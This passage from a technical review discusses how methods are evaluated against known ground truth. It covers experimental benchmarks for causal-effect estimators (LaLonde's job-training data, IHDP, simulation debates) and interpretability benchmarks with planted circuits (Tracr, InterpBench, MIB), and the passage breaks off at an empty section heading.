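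Dehejia concluded that a careful analyst would trust matching only for the middle column. By this point the two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what they implied. Smith and Todd saw little support for the claim that matching is generally reliable. Dehejia denied having made that claim, and argued that a method is useful if its estimates become visibly unstable when it isn't working. That argument has some merit, but three samples from one experiment are weak evidence that instability will reveal when matching fails, especially since everyone involved already knew the right answers.

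### Imbens and Xu's reassessment

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with ten estimators, including modern machine-learning ones. They separate two requirements. *Overlap* means the survey contains some people similar to each kind of participant. *Unconfoundedness* means that, once we account for the covariates, whether someone was a participant or a survey respondent is unrelated to what they would have earned without the programme.

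On Dehejia and Wahba's subset with the CPS men, every method that adjusted for covariates gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then trimmed the samples to improve overlap, and the estimates moved much closer together. But the PSID estimates now clustered around a negative effect, while the benchmark for the trimmed sample was $306, a gap that chance could explain. Most estimates for LaLonde's original men were also negative. All these estimators assume unconfoundedness, so if that assumption fails, their estimates can be close together and all be wrong.

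A *placebo test* gives some evidence on this without an experiment. Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place, so the true effect was zero. With the experiment's controls, the estimates were close to zero. With the survey men as controls, every method found a large negative effect, even after trimming. The test isn't conclusive, because it has to leave out 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis includes as covariates. Still, the result gives little reason to believe the covariates capture everything relevant.

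Imbens and Xu therefore suspect that the success with the CPS men gave researchers false confidence. Most methodological papers use Dehejia and Wahba's subset combined with the CPS, and estimators appear to recover the benchmark unusually well on that sample. Although nobody filtered the cases deliberately, testing methods mostly on the sample where they work creates much the same problem.

A miss is also hard to interpret. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) object that studies like Dehejia and Wahba's confound the method of assignment with other features of the study. Besides not entering the lottery, the survey men lived in different places and answered different questionnaires, so an estimator could miss $886 for reasons unrelated to how well it handles self-selection. To avoid this, Shadish and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a randomised or a non-randomised study, so that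 the two groups differed only in how people came to be treated.

### What one experiment provides

The $886 estimate has a standard error of $476, which gives a 95% interval from about −$47 to $1,819. An estimator that always returned zero would fall inside that interval. Suppose one estimator always returns the true effect and another is always $500 too high. The worse estimator would be closer to a benchmark this noisy about 30% of the time. With ten independent experiments of the same precision, this would fall to about 5%. LaLonde's many combinations of method and survey group can't replace additional experiments, because for the men they are all compared with a single experimental estimate, based on the same 297 participants and 425 controls.

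An experiment also can't reveal individual effects. An average gain of $1,000 might mean that everyone gained $1,000, or that half gained $3,000 and half lost $1,000. Researchers can compare averages within groups of similar people, but the groups soon become small, and pooling information across them requires a model. Imbens and Xu used a causal forest to estimate how the effect varied with the covariates. Its estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS men, even though the average effect with the CPS men was about right. Trimming only partly closed the gap. This suggests that individual estimates can be bad even when the average is good. But the experimental estimates also come from a causal forest, so using them as labels reintroduces the risk of congeniality bias.

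Twins are one possible way around this. *SurvHTE-Bench* includes a dataset in which one twin in each pair counts as treated and the other as untreated, and each twin's outcome stands in for the other's missing outcome. This gives every pair a label, provided that twins are interchangeable.

### Turning trials into observational data

Few researchers were using experimental benchmarks. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from computer science conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that included an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and only 6 compared estimated effects with the effects of real interventions on real data. Of the 61 that used real data in some way, 16 relied only on judging whether the results made sense.

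Gentzel, Garant and Jensen suggested experimenting on software. A database can run the same query under two settings, so researchers can observe both potential outcomes, much as they can in a neural network. In one test, they fitted a causal model to real software data and used it to generate synthetic data. Three algorithms ranked differently on the real and synthetic data for some of the systems. The ranking also depended on which algorithm had produced the causal model.

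*How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2020) showed how to get many more test cases from existing randomised trials by discarding patients so that treatment looks non-random. Suppose a trial has 200 older and 200 younger patients, with half of each group treated. Without treatment, older patients score 10 and younger ones 20, and treatment adds 5 for everyone. For each patient, the researchers draw a treatment at random, choosing "treated" with probability 0.8 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones. They keep the patient only if the draw matches the treatment the patient actually received.

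On average this leaves 80 treated and 20 untreated older patients, and 20 treated and 80 untreated younger ones. The treated now average 17 and the untreated 18, so the treatment looks harmful. An estimator that adjusts properly for age should still recover the effect of 5, which can be checked against the full trial. This design avoids Shadish and colleagues' objection because everyone comes from the same study. However, it discards half the sample, and the researchers choose how the bias arises. Even if they hide the variable that causes it, they can't reproduce whatever unrecorded differences separated LaLonde's participants from the survey men.

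Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen ran seven methods on 37 datasets. On the trials, the software systems and several scientific simulators, the methods performed about equally well. On semi-synthetic datasets, including some from the ACIC competition, their performance differed much more. One explanation is that the simulated outcomes are more complicated than real ones. Another is that the subsampling rule was too simple, but the methods still performed similarly when it used two covariates instead of one. These results concern only average effects, so they don't show that the methods would be equally good at estimating individual effects.

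### Simulated truth against observable scores

*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) examines how estimators of individual effects chosen on the standard benchmarks perform on real data. The study covers 19 estimators and 117 benchmark instances, but 100 of the instances are versions of IHDP and only five are real datasets, mostly from marketing and retail.

Real data don't show individual effects, so companies use scores they can compute from observed outcomes. One is the average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated among the 20% of people with the largest predicted effects. The Qini score compares targeting people in the model's order with targeting them at random. RATE is similar but gives more weight to the people ranked highest.

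On the semi-simulated data, where both kinds of score are available, Panagopoulos chose the estimator with the lowest root-mean-square error against the simulated truth. Its average ranks on the three observable scores were 13, 12.3 and 10.3 out of 19. An estimator picked at random would have an average rank of 10.

It would be a mistake to read this as showing that the simulated truth misleads. On simulated data the true effects are known, so the observable scores may be the ones at fault. Panagopoulos acknowledges that they have well-known limitations, and at least three could matter here:

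- They measure a different thing. A model that doubles every effect puts people in a perfect order but has a large error.
- They are noisy in small samples. The top fifth of all 747 IHDP children would contain only about 28 treated children, if treatment were equally common there.
- They compare raw averages, which is only fair if treatment is random. In IHDP and ACIC 2016 it isn't.

The observable scores don't agree very well with each other either. Two of them rank a random pair of estimators in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 63% for an observable score and one based on the simulated truth. (Panagopoulos reports these as average rank correlations of 0.355 and 0.256.) The difference is statistically clear but small.

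Panagopoulos's second comparison avoids part of this problem by using the same observable scores on simulated and real data, but the rankings still didn't transfer. The X-learner (a method that combines outcome models with a direct estimate of the effect) and a neural network called DragonNet did best on the semi-simulated data, while the DR-learner and R-learner did best on the real data. The DR-learner and R-learner target the effect directly, so we would expect this result if real effects are simpler than the ones in IHDP, but five datasets are too few to establish that.

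There is also one matched pair of real and simulated datasets. Criteo is an advertising dataset with nearly 14 million rows, and Criteo-ITE has the same covariates and treatments but simulated outcomes. Panagopoulos ran six estimators once on each. The T-learner with boosted trees came first on the simulated version and tied for second on the real one, where the X-learner with boosted trees won. Panagopoulos describes the transfer between the two as incomplete rather than absent. But the ranking on simulated data used error against the true effects, while the ranking on real data used scores computed from observable data, so differences between the rankings can't be attributed to the simulated outcomes alone.

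### The case for simulation

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that synthetic experiments are indispensable and that the problem is how researchers use them. Only a simulation contains the true answer to a question about an individual. It also lets researchers change one assumption while holding everything else fixed. After almost forty years of work on LaLonde's data, economists still can't say exactly how much of the remaining error comes from missing covariates and how much from differences between the surveys. In a simulation, they could introduce each source of error separately.

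In one of their experiments, they tested CausalNF, a neural method for questions such as what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. They trained it on data from two causal models that produce exactly the same observable data but imply different answers to such questions. CausalNF consistently learned one of the two models, so it made large errors whenever the other was true. Observational data could never reveal these errors. The XOR network presented a similar difficulty, because many circuits fitted the same behaviour.

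Poinsot and colleagues are also wary of the compromise of fitting a generator to real data. RealCause is a popular tool for this, and its original paper reported an error of 0.17 on an IHDP dataset where the true average effect was 4.02. They reproduced that figure, but when they changed only the random seed, the average error was 0.38 and the maximum was 1.77. When they kept the seed and changed the IHDP dataset, the average was 0.95 and the maximum was 9.45. The ranking of methods changed too, and the best under one seed could be among the worst under another. They conclude that researchers should test such generators on fully synthetic data before relying on them.

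### Common ground

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Poinsot and colleagues say that synthetic data are necessary but not sufficient, since nobody can simulate an influence they haven't thought of, and they want more trials paired with observational data. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen want to use real interventions alongside synthetic tests, not in place of them, and Panagopoulos considers semi-simulated benchmarks useful as stress tests. Both sides also agree that a researcher's choices in building a simulation can favour some methods. Poinsot and colleagues say every study should therefore disclose the causal models it covers, the questions it addresses, the training data, the procedure that generates the cases, and the resulting mix of cases.

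They still differ on what to do first. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen would treat most results without real interventions as exploratory, while Poinsot and colleagues would start with fully synthetic tests and add realism later. Interpreting conflicts between simulated and real results is harder. A simulation supports a conditional claim, such as that one estimator beats another if the effect has a certain shape. A poor result on real data doesn't refute that claim, because the condition may not hold there or the observable score may have ranked the estimators wrongly. Telling these apart requires knowledge of the setting that neither kind of benchmark provides.

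## Networks trained to contain a known circuit: InterpBench

Researchers who plant an algorithm in a network know the right answer in advance, as they do with simulated data. The hard part is planting it without making the network very unlike an ordinary one.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct approach involves no training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol (token) in its input, and every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers contain several *heads*, which carry information from one position to another. The layers between them, called MLPs, process each position separately. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond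 to these two kinds of layer.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. It first creates a variable that is 1 wherever the symbol is "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages that variable over the positions so far.

To compile this, Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. It converts operations on single positions into MLPs and operations that combine positions into attention heads. It then places each of these in a layer after the ones it depends on, gives each variable its own dimensions, and writes the weights. In the example, each token's list has 14 numbers, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the intermediate variable and one holds the answer. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation, and the other two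 layers do nothing.

Anyone can check a proposed explanation of such a network against the program. But most of the network's weights and activations are zero, and its variables never overlap. Ordinary networks, by contrast, are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features share dimensions (*superposition*). A method that just listed the components with nonzero weights would do very well on a compiled network and be useless on an ordinary one, much as sorting by variance did well on simulated causal graphs.

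Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, which forces some overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that this leaves the structure unchanged and that components that were entirely zero stay zero. Instead, they use the compiled network as a specification and train a new network to match it internally.

### Training a network's internals

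InterpBench builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Researchers first decide which network component should represent which program variable. They then run the program and the network on one input, replace the value of a variable and its matching component with the values they take on another input, and train the network to match the program's output.

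Call the original input the base, b, and the input that supplies the swapped value the source, s. Let I(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on b when V takes the value it has on s. The loss for one variable V is

L_IIT = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss( I(program, b, s, V), I(network, b, s, C_V) ),

where C_V is the component assigned to V, and Loss is any standard measure of the difference between two outputs. If the loss is zero, every swap of that component has the effect the program predicts.

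Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only when both inputs, p and q, are 1. It has two components:

A = 0.45p + 0.05q

B = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if A + B is greater than 1, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose A is meant to stand for p and B for q. We start with the base input p = 0, q = 1 and replace A with its value from the source input p = 1, q = 0. The program now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs "true". In the network, A is 0.45 and B is 0.5, so it outputs "false". The network matches the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps. This share, 81.25%, is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. One training update raised it to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary outputs.

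But this training never swaps the values of components that have no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose the components compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network adds them up. With base input x = 1 and source input x = 4, the ordinary output is 5. Replacing the first component's value with its value from the source input gives 14, which is the program's answer for x = 4, so the network passes. Doing the same to the second component gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though that component should not affect the output.

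The strict version therefore adds a second loss:

L_strict = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss( y_b, I(network, b, s, U) ),

where U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct answer for b. In words, swapping U should change nothing. A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. U can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself has no effect.

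In the original procedure, each strictness step swapped only one component outside the circuit. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that two heads outside the circuit could both help with the task undetected if a later layer ignored whichever one was swapped. They therefore swapped each outside component with probability one half, so that training often swaps several at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 networks they added after their main evaluation.

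### The benchmark and its checks

InterpBench has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an earlier collection. Their tasks include removing repeated tokens and spotting spam keywords. The remaining network contains a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. That circuit works out which of two names should come next in a sentence.

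Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until each passed both tests with a score of 100% on validation data, meaning that swaps inside the circuit had the effect the program predicts and swaps outside it did not change the answer. Networks trained without the strictness loss often failed the second test.

They also tried replacements that the training hadn't used. Replacing a single outside component with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes had a large effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed the answer 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable. Part of the effect could come from the constants that the strictness loss permits, since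 zeroing removes them.

A tougher check replaced all the outside components with their averages at once. Accuracy stayed at 100% in two of the fourteen networks that choose among categories and fell to between 63% and 97% in the other twelve. The network that computes the fraction of "x" symbols, a number from 0 to 1, fell to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original. With a tolerance of 0.25, it reached only 84%. Gupta and colleagues point out that so many replacements at once can create activations unlike any the network normally produces, as happens in ordinary networks too. That may be so, but replacing a constant component with its average would change nothing, so some of the outside components must vary in ways that the one-at-a-time test largely misses.

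To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared these networks with ones of the same size trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the "x" task, they measured how far each network's weight distribution was from that of the ordinary network, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They then ran a circuit-finding method called ACDC at various settings, removed whatever it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of strictly trained networks correlated with those of ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

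So InterpBench's networks are much more like ordinary ones than Tracr's are. But the comparison is with tiny networks that each do one algorithmic task, not with language models. The second check also depends on ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark tests.

### Five methods compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing connections and discarding those whose replacement barely matters.
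- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that marks which components to keep. A second version masks connections instead.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing each connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
- EAP-IG is a variant of EAP that averages gradients over several points to get a better estimate.

Each method's score is roughly the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other methods, and the last column gives the probability that one of ACDC's 16 scores, chosen at random, is higher than a random score from the other method.

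| ACDC against | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |

The gap between ACDC and component-level probing was a new finding, because the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison based mostly on circuits found by hand. The other results are less clear than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They call ACDC substantially better than both versions of subnetwork probing, but 54% is below their own 56% threshold for a small effect. They also describe EAP-IG as being as good as ACDC because the difference isn't statistically significant, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

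### Installing and searching with the same operation

InterpBench uses interchange interventions both to train the circuit into the network and to verify that it is there. ACDC also replaces activations, searching for circuits by measuring how the output changes, and EAP and EAP-IG approximate those changes with gradients. Validation can be circular when a benchmark and the methods it tests rely on the same kind of operation, as they do here, but how much this matters depends on what a *circuit* is supposed to be.

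If a circuit is just the set of components that change the answer when swapped, the labels are close to perfect, because training made them true and validation on fresh inputs confirmed them. Finding those components is still a real test, because a method isn't told which they are and can fail, as EAP often did. A good score shows that the method can recover a known causal structure on inputs like those used in training. There is no guarantee on other inputs, because the strictness loss doesn't constrain the components outside the circuit there. The labels also apply only to whole attention heads, because training doesn't constrain the parts inside them.

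If a circuit is meant to be the network's mechanism in some fuller sense than how the network responds to interventions, using InterpBench's labels as ground truth assumes that interventions are the right way to find that mechanism.

Certifying one swap at a time can also miss interactions that appear only when two components change together, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose the output contains the term (a − a₀)(b − b₀), where a and b are the activations of two components and a₀ and b₀ are their normal values on some prompt. If changing one component doesn't affect the other, the term is zero whenever only one of them changes, so single swaps on that prompt can't reveal it. For idealised linear connections and interactions up to the third degree, single swaps miss 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible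 mechanisms with two components and 71% with five.

These figures are for a single prompt. InterpBench trains on many pairs of inputs, which cover many more combinations, so its blind spot should be smaller. Interactions may also be weak in practice. In the GPT-2 name circuit, Kadu and colleagues found that in the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size.

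The more immediate concern is the ranking, because the strictness loss widens the gap between circuit and outside components on the quantity ACDC uses to decide what to keep. In 11 of the 16 main networks, swapping any component of the circuit changed the answer every time, while no outside component in any of the 16 changed it more than 9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on the name circuit in the real GPT-2 small. There, components in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest (leaving out one early layer), and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones.

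The training may also put EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, at a disadvantage against ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% on both tests. They suggest this could explain the two methods' poor results.

IHDP had a similar problem. Its labels were all correct, but its design favored one family of methods, as Curth and colleagues showed by changing one formula. The equivalent test here would be to rank the five methods again on networks whose circuits were created in a different way. Compiled networks are one option, although their zeros would introduce a different bias. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both compiled and trained networks and generally found the circuits harder to recover in the trained ones, but they compared all five methods only on the trained ones.

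Some evidence suggests that the bias is limited. EAP-IG also uses gradients, and it came close to ACDC. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) presents a newer method that makes no interventions and roughly matches EAP-IG on these networks. So a method can do well on the benchmark without sharing its operation, though methods that share it may still have an advantage.

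### The dispute over planted circuits

A 2025 exchange on an online forum discussed whether planted circuits can validate tools meant for natural models. It began when a researcher complained that interpretability had borrowed its habits from mainstream machine learning, where public benchmarks quickly eliminate bad ideas, but had no such filter of its own. Several popular methods had stalled once follow-up work showed that their insights were mostly noise or held only in selected cases. The researcher recalled a study that applied standard neuroscience techniques to an old microprocessor. Engineers knew exactly how the chip worked, but the analyses produced plausible explanations that were entirely wrong.

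One of InterpBench's creators replied that the microprocessor study pointed to a solution, which was to require methods to succeed on systems with known ground truth. Researchers could then concentrate on making the test system realistic enough instead of guarding against every possible source of error. The creator acknowledged that InterpBench could have been better executed, but said that people could improve on the idea step by step.

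The first researcher agreed that this work was valuable but saw a dilemma. You can't be sure that a realistically trained model learned the algorithm you expected, but if you force it to learn a particular one, the training and the algorithm may not be realistic. InterpBench scores therefore can't be trusted the way scores on a general knowledge test can, and researchers still need the ordinary safeguards of science.

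The two were close, and the small gradients support the more cautious view. Designers can't treat realism as a single quantity to keep increasing, because InterpBench's networks had ordinary-looking weights and still differed from ordinary networks in a way that may have changed the ranking. The main realism checks didn't detect this difference.

A method's failure on InterpBench is good evidence against it only if the cause of the failure is likely to be present in larger models too. If EAP failed because of unusually small gradients, for example, it might do better on a large model that doesn't have them. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' case for treating the benchmark as a minimum standard. They acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on a large model.

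### Later benchmarks with known circuits

Some later work tries to make the planted circuits less artificial. *MIB* describes the tasks in such benchmarks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. InterpBench's networks also each do only one thing. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several known circuits into one network and routed them through the same MLP. They hoped this would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in ordinary networks often do, and so make the networks a useful test for sparse autoencoders. They ran out of time to check whether it had produced such neurons.

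AgenticInterpBench uses the original networks for a different task. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent the location of a circuit and ask it what each part does. They traced 163 components in 84 networks back to the program variables each was trained to implement, and labelled each component with one of five roles and a short description. The circuits are small, averaging about two components each.

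Their agent inspects a component, proposes an explanation and tests it by intervening. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it assigned 79% of the roles correctly, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Descriptions were harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on them, at 0.59 out of 1, and described the overall task correctly for 83% of the networks. But the agent also sees example inputs and outputs, so it might have guessed some of the tasks without learning anything from the internals.

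These labels come from the program's source code, and an agent is less likely to have read the answers because the networks are obscure. Khan and colleagues left out the name circuit for that reason. The labels still depend on interchange intervention training having put each variable in its intended place. The description scores also depend on two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the models tested. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two judges' scores to limit bias from this overlap, and found substantial agreement with human raters on a sample of 17 components.

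## Circuits scored by the model's own outputs: the MIB circuit track

InterpBench's labels come from circuits that researchers trained into small networks. Nobody has labels like that for an ordinary language model, so most researchers judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, and the other, methods for locating individual variables. The circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four kinds of task: choosing the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It also includes one small network with a planted circuit, so readers can compare behavioural labels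 with known ones.

### The faithfulness ratio

In the name task, a sentence might begin with Mary and John going to the store and end with "John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each prompt is paired with a counterfactual prompt. In this example, a third person gives the apple, so nothing favours Mary over John. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace the activations on all connections outside the circuit with their values from the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit contains everything the model uses to pick Mary, the replacement shouldn't affect that choice.

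The measured quantity, m, is a difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. It is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The *faithfulness* of a circuit C in a network N is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every connection replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3.1 for the circuit under test. Then f is 2.1/3, or 0.7. The ratio can also exceed 1, because some components push against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out. With m at 4.9, f would be 1.3.

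Whether 1.3 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Some researchers want the components that help the model do the task, while others want a circuit that behaves like the model, faults included. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. A method gives every connection an importance score, and they build circuits of ten sizes from the top-scoring connections, from 0.1% of the network up to all of it. If C_k is the circuit containing a share k of the connections, the scores are

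CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Here are two invented methods, with only four sizes and straight lines between them:

| | f at 0% | f at 10% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
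|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.34 |

Method B's circuits do the task better than the model does, which gives the method a better CPR but a worse CMD. Real scores can be more extreme. The best CPR for the name task on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, was 3.20.

Both integrals run over size on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 2% of the connections account for only 2% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% and were perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.014. A CMD near zero is therefore weak evidence about the smallest circuits, which a person could most easily read. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections account for half the range. Random importance scores get a CMD of about 0.75 on GPT-2, as we would expect if circuits reproduced nothing until they contained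 half the network.

### Four ways to find a circuit

*Exact patching* replaces one connection at a time and records how much m changes, so the number of runs grows with the number of connections. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so exact patching has scores only for the two smallest language models.

*Attribution patching* estimates all those changes at once from gradients. If an activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the counterfactual, the estimate is (a − a′) times the slope of m at a. EAP, one of the methods in the InterpBench comparison, applies this estimate to connections.

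The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes. Suppose m rises one for one with a until a reaches 1, and then stays flat. If a is 2 and a′ is 0, the replacement lowers m by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points from a′ to a. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in a gives an estimate of 0.8. One version of EAP-IG takes its intermediate points between the two prompts' inputs, and another takes them between activations, layer by layer.

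*Learned masks* assign each connection an estimated likelihood of belonging to the circuit. Training adjusts these estimates to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off as many connections as possible. Unlike exact patching, this method considers many connections at once. Mueller and colleagues used a version called uniform gradient sampling, which needed too much memory for the larger models.

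The *information flow routes* method scores a connection without intervening on the model, by measuring how similar the sending component's output is to the receiving component's total input. A close match suggests that the sender supplied much of that input, but not that the model's answer depends on the sender's contribution.

### Behavioural scores beside a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues followed InterpBench's procedure and trained a six-layer network to contain a simplified version of the name circuit. They score methods on this planted circuit by AUROC, the ranking probability used in the InterpBench comparison. The table shows AUROC beside CMD for the same task on GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion parameters).

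| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

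Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, below random scores. Information flow routes tie with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but their behavioural scores are poor. On the name task in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, their CMD is worse than random.

Mueller and colleagues were surprised that exact patching didn't always win, since it computes the effects that EAP only approximates. They suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. That could explain some of the result, but noisy estimates should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that. Reversing the method's ranking would have given 0.72. They also suggest that the effect of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. But the learned mask does consider many together, and it wasn't the best method either.

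A more basic problem is that the columns describe different networks. Exact patching also did badly on Qwen 2.5, where the score is behavioural. Mueller and colleagues ran ten methods on all three networks. Across those methods, the known-circuit scores have a rank correlation of about zero with the GPT-2 scores and about 0.65 with the Qwen scores, so how well behavioural scores seem to track the true circuit depends on which network they come from. One network with a planted circuit can't settle the question, especially as random scores got 0.44 on it when they should average 0.5.

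The planted circuit does allow an automated check of completeness, which the other models don't. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists completeness as one of three separate tests of a circuit. The circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour (faithfulness), contain nothing unnecessary (minimality) and leave out nothing the model uses (completeness). Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automated completeness score for models whose circuit is unknown.

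Suppose two attention heads each work out the right name, and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. A circuit with either head alone has a faithfulness of 1. The complete circuit includes both heads, but it can't score any higher and it is larger, so a benchmark that favours small circuits will rank it last. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation *overdetermination* and argues that it is common in neural networks. AUROC against a known circuit would penalise a method for missing one of the heads.

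Later entrants have mostly competed on behavioural scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used MIB and drew eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the importance scores of several existing methods. Another dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training prompts. Both improved on some of the earlier behavioural scores, but the known-circuit column is blank for every new entry, so the results don't show whether the new circuits are closer to the truth. The contest scored entries on a private test set with unfamiliar names, which guards against overfitting to particular words but not to the replacement procedure, which was the same.

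### Methods that match the scoring

MIB's results show how much a method gains from using the same replacement as the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues ran three versions of EAP. One estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its counterfactual value, another with its average over many prompts, and the third with a constant optimised to do as little damage as possible. The benchmark always scores circuits with counterfactual values.

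| Replacement used by EAP | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The counterfactual version had a better CMD than the averaging version in all eleven combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the circuit is found and scored under similar conditions. On the known circuit, the counterfactual version loses its tenfold advantage and the averaging version comes out ahead, though the differences are too small to show that averaging is better.

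This is the congeniality bias that Curth and van der Schaar measured in causal inference, though it has a reasonable defence here. Mueller and colleagues point out that the counterfactual largely defines the task. Replacing one name with a random one tests how the model chooses between two names, rather than how it produces a name at all. A method that uses averages measures something somewhat different, and a benchmark can fairly mark it down for that, but its low score is then not evidence that it is worse at finding circuits in general.

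MIB also counts all of a component's outgoing connections as part of the circuit, so methods that select whole components quickly reach the size limit. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably why those methods do badly. The learned mask is trained to match the full model's outputs, which is close to what CMD measures. On GPT-2 it did as well as EAP-IG on CMD, but its CPR was only 0.97, compared with 1.85 for the version of EAP-IG that works on inputs.

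### How the score depends on the replacement

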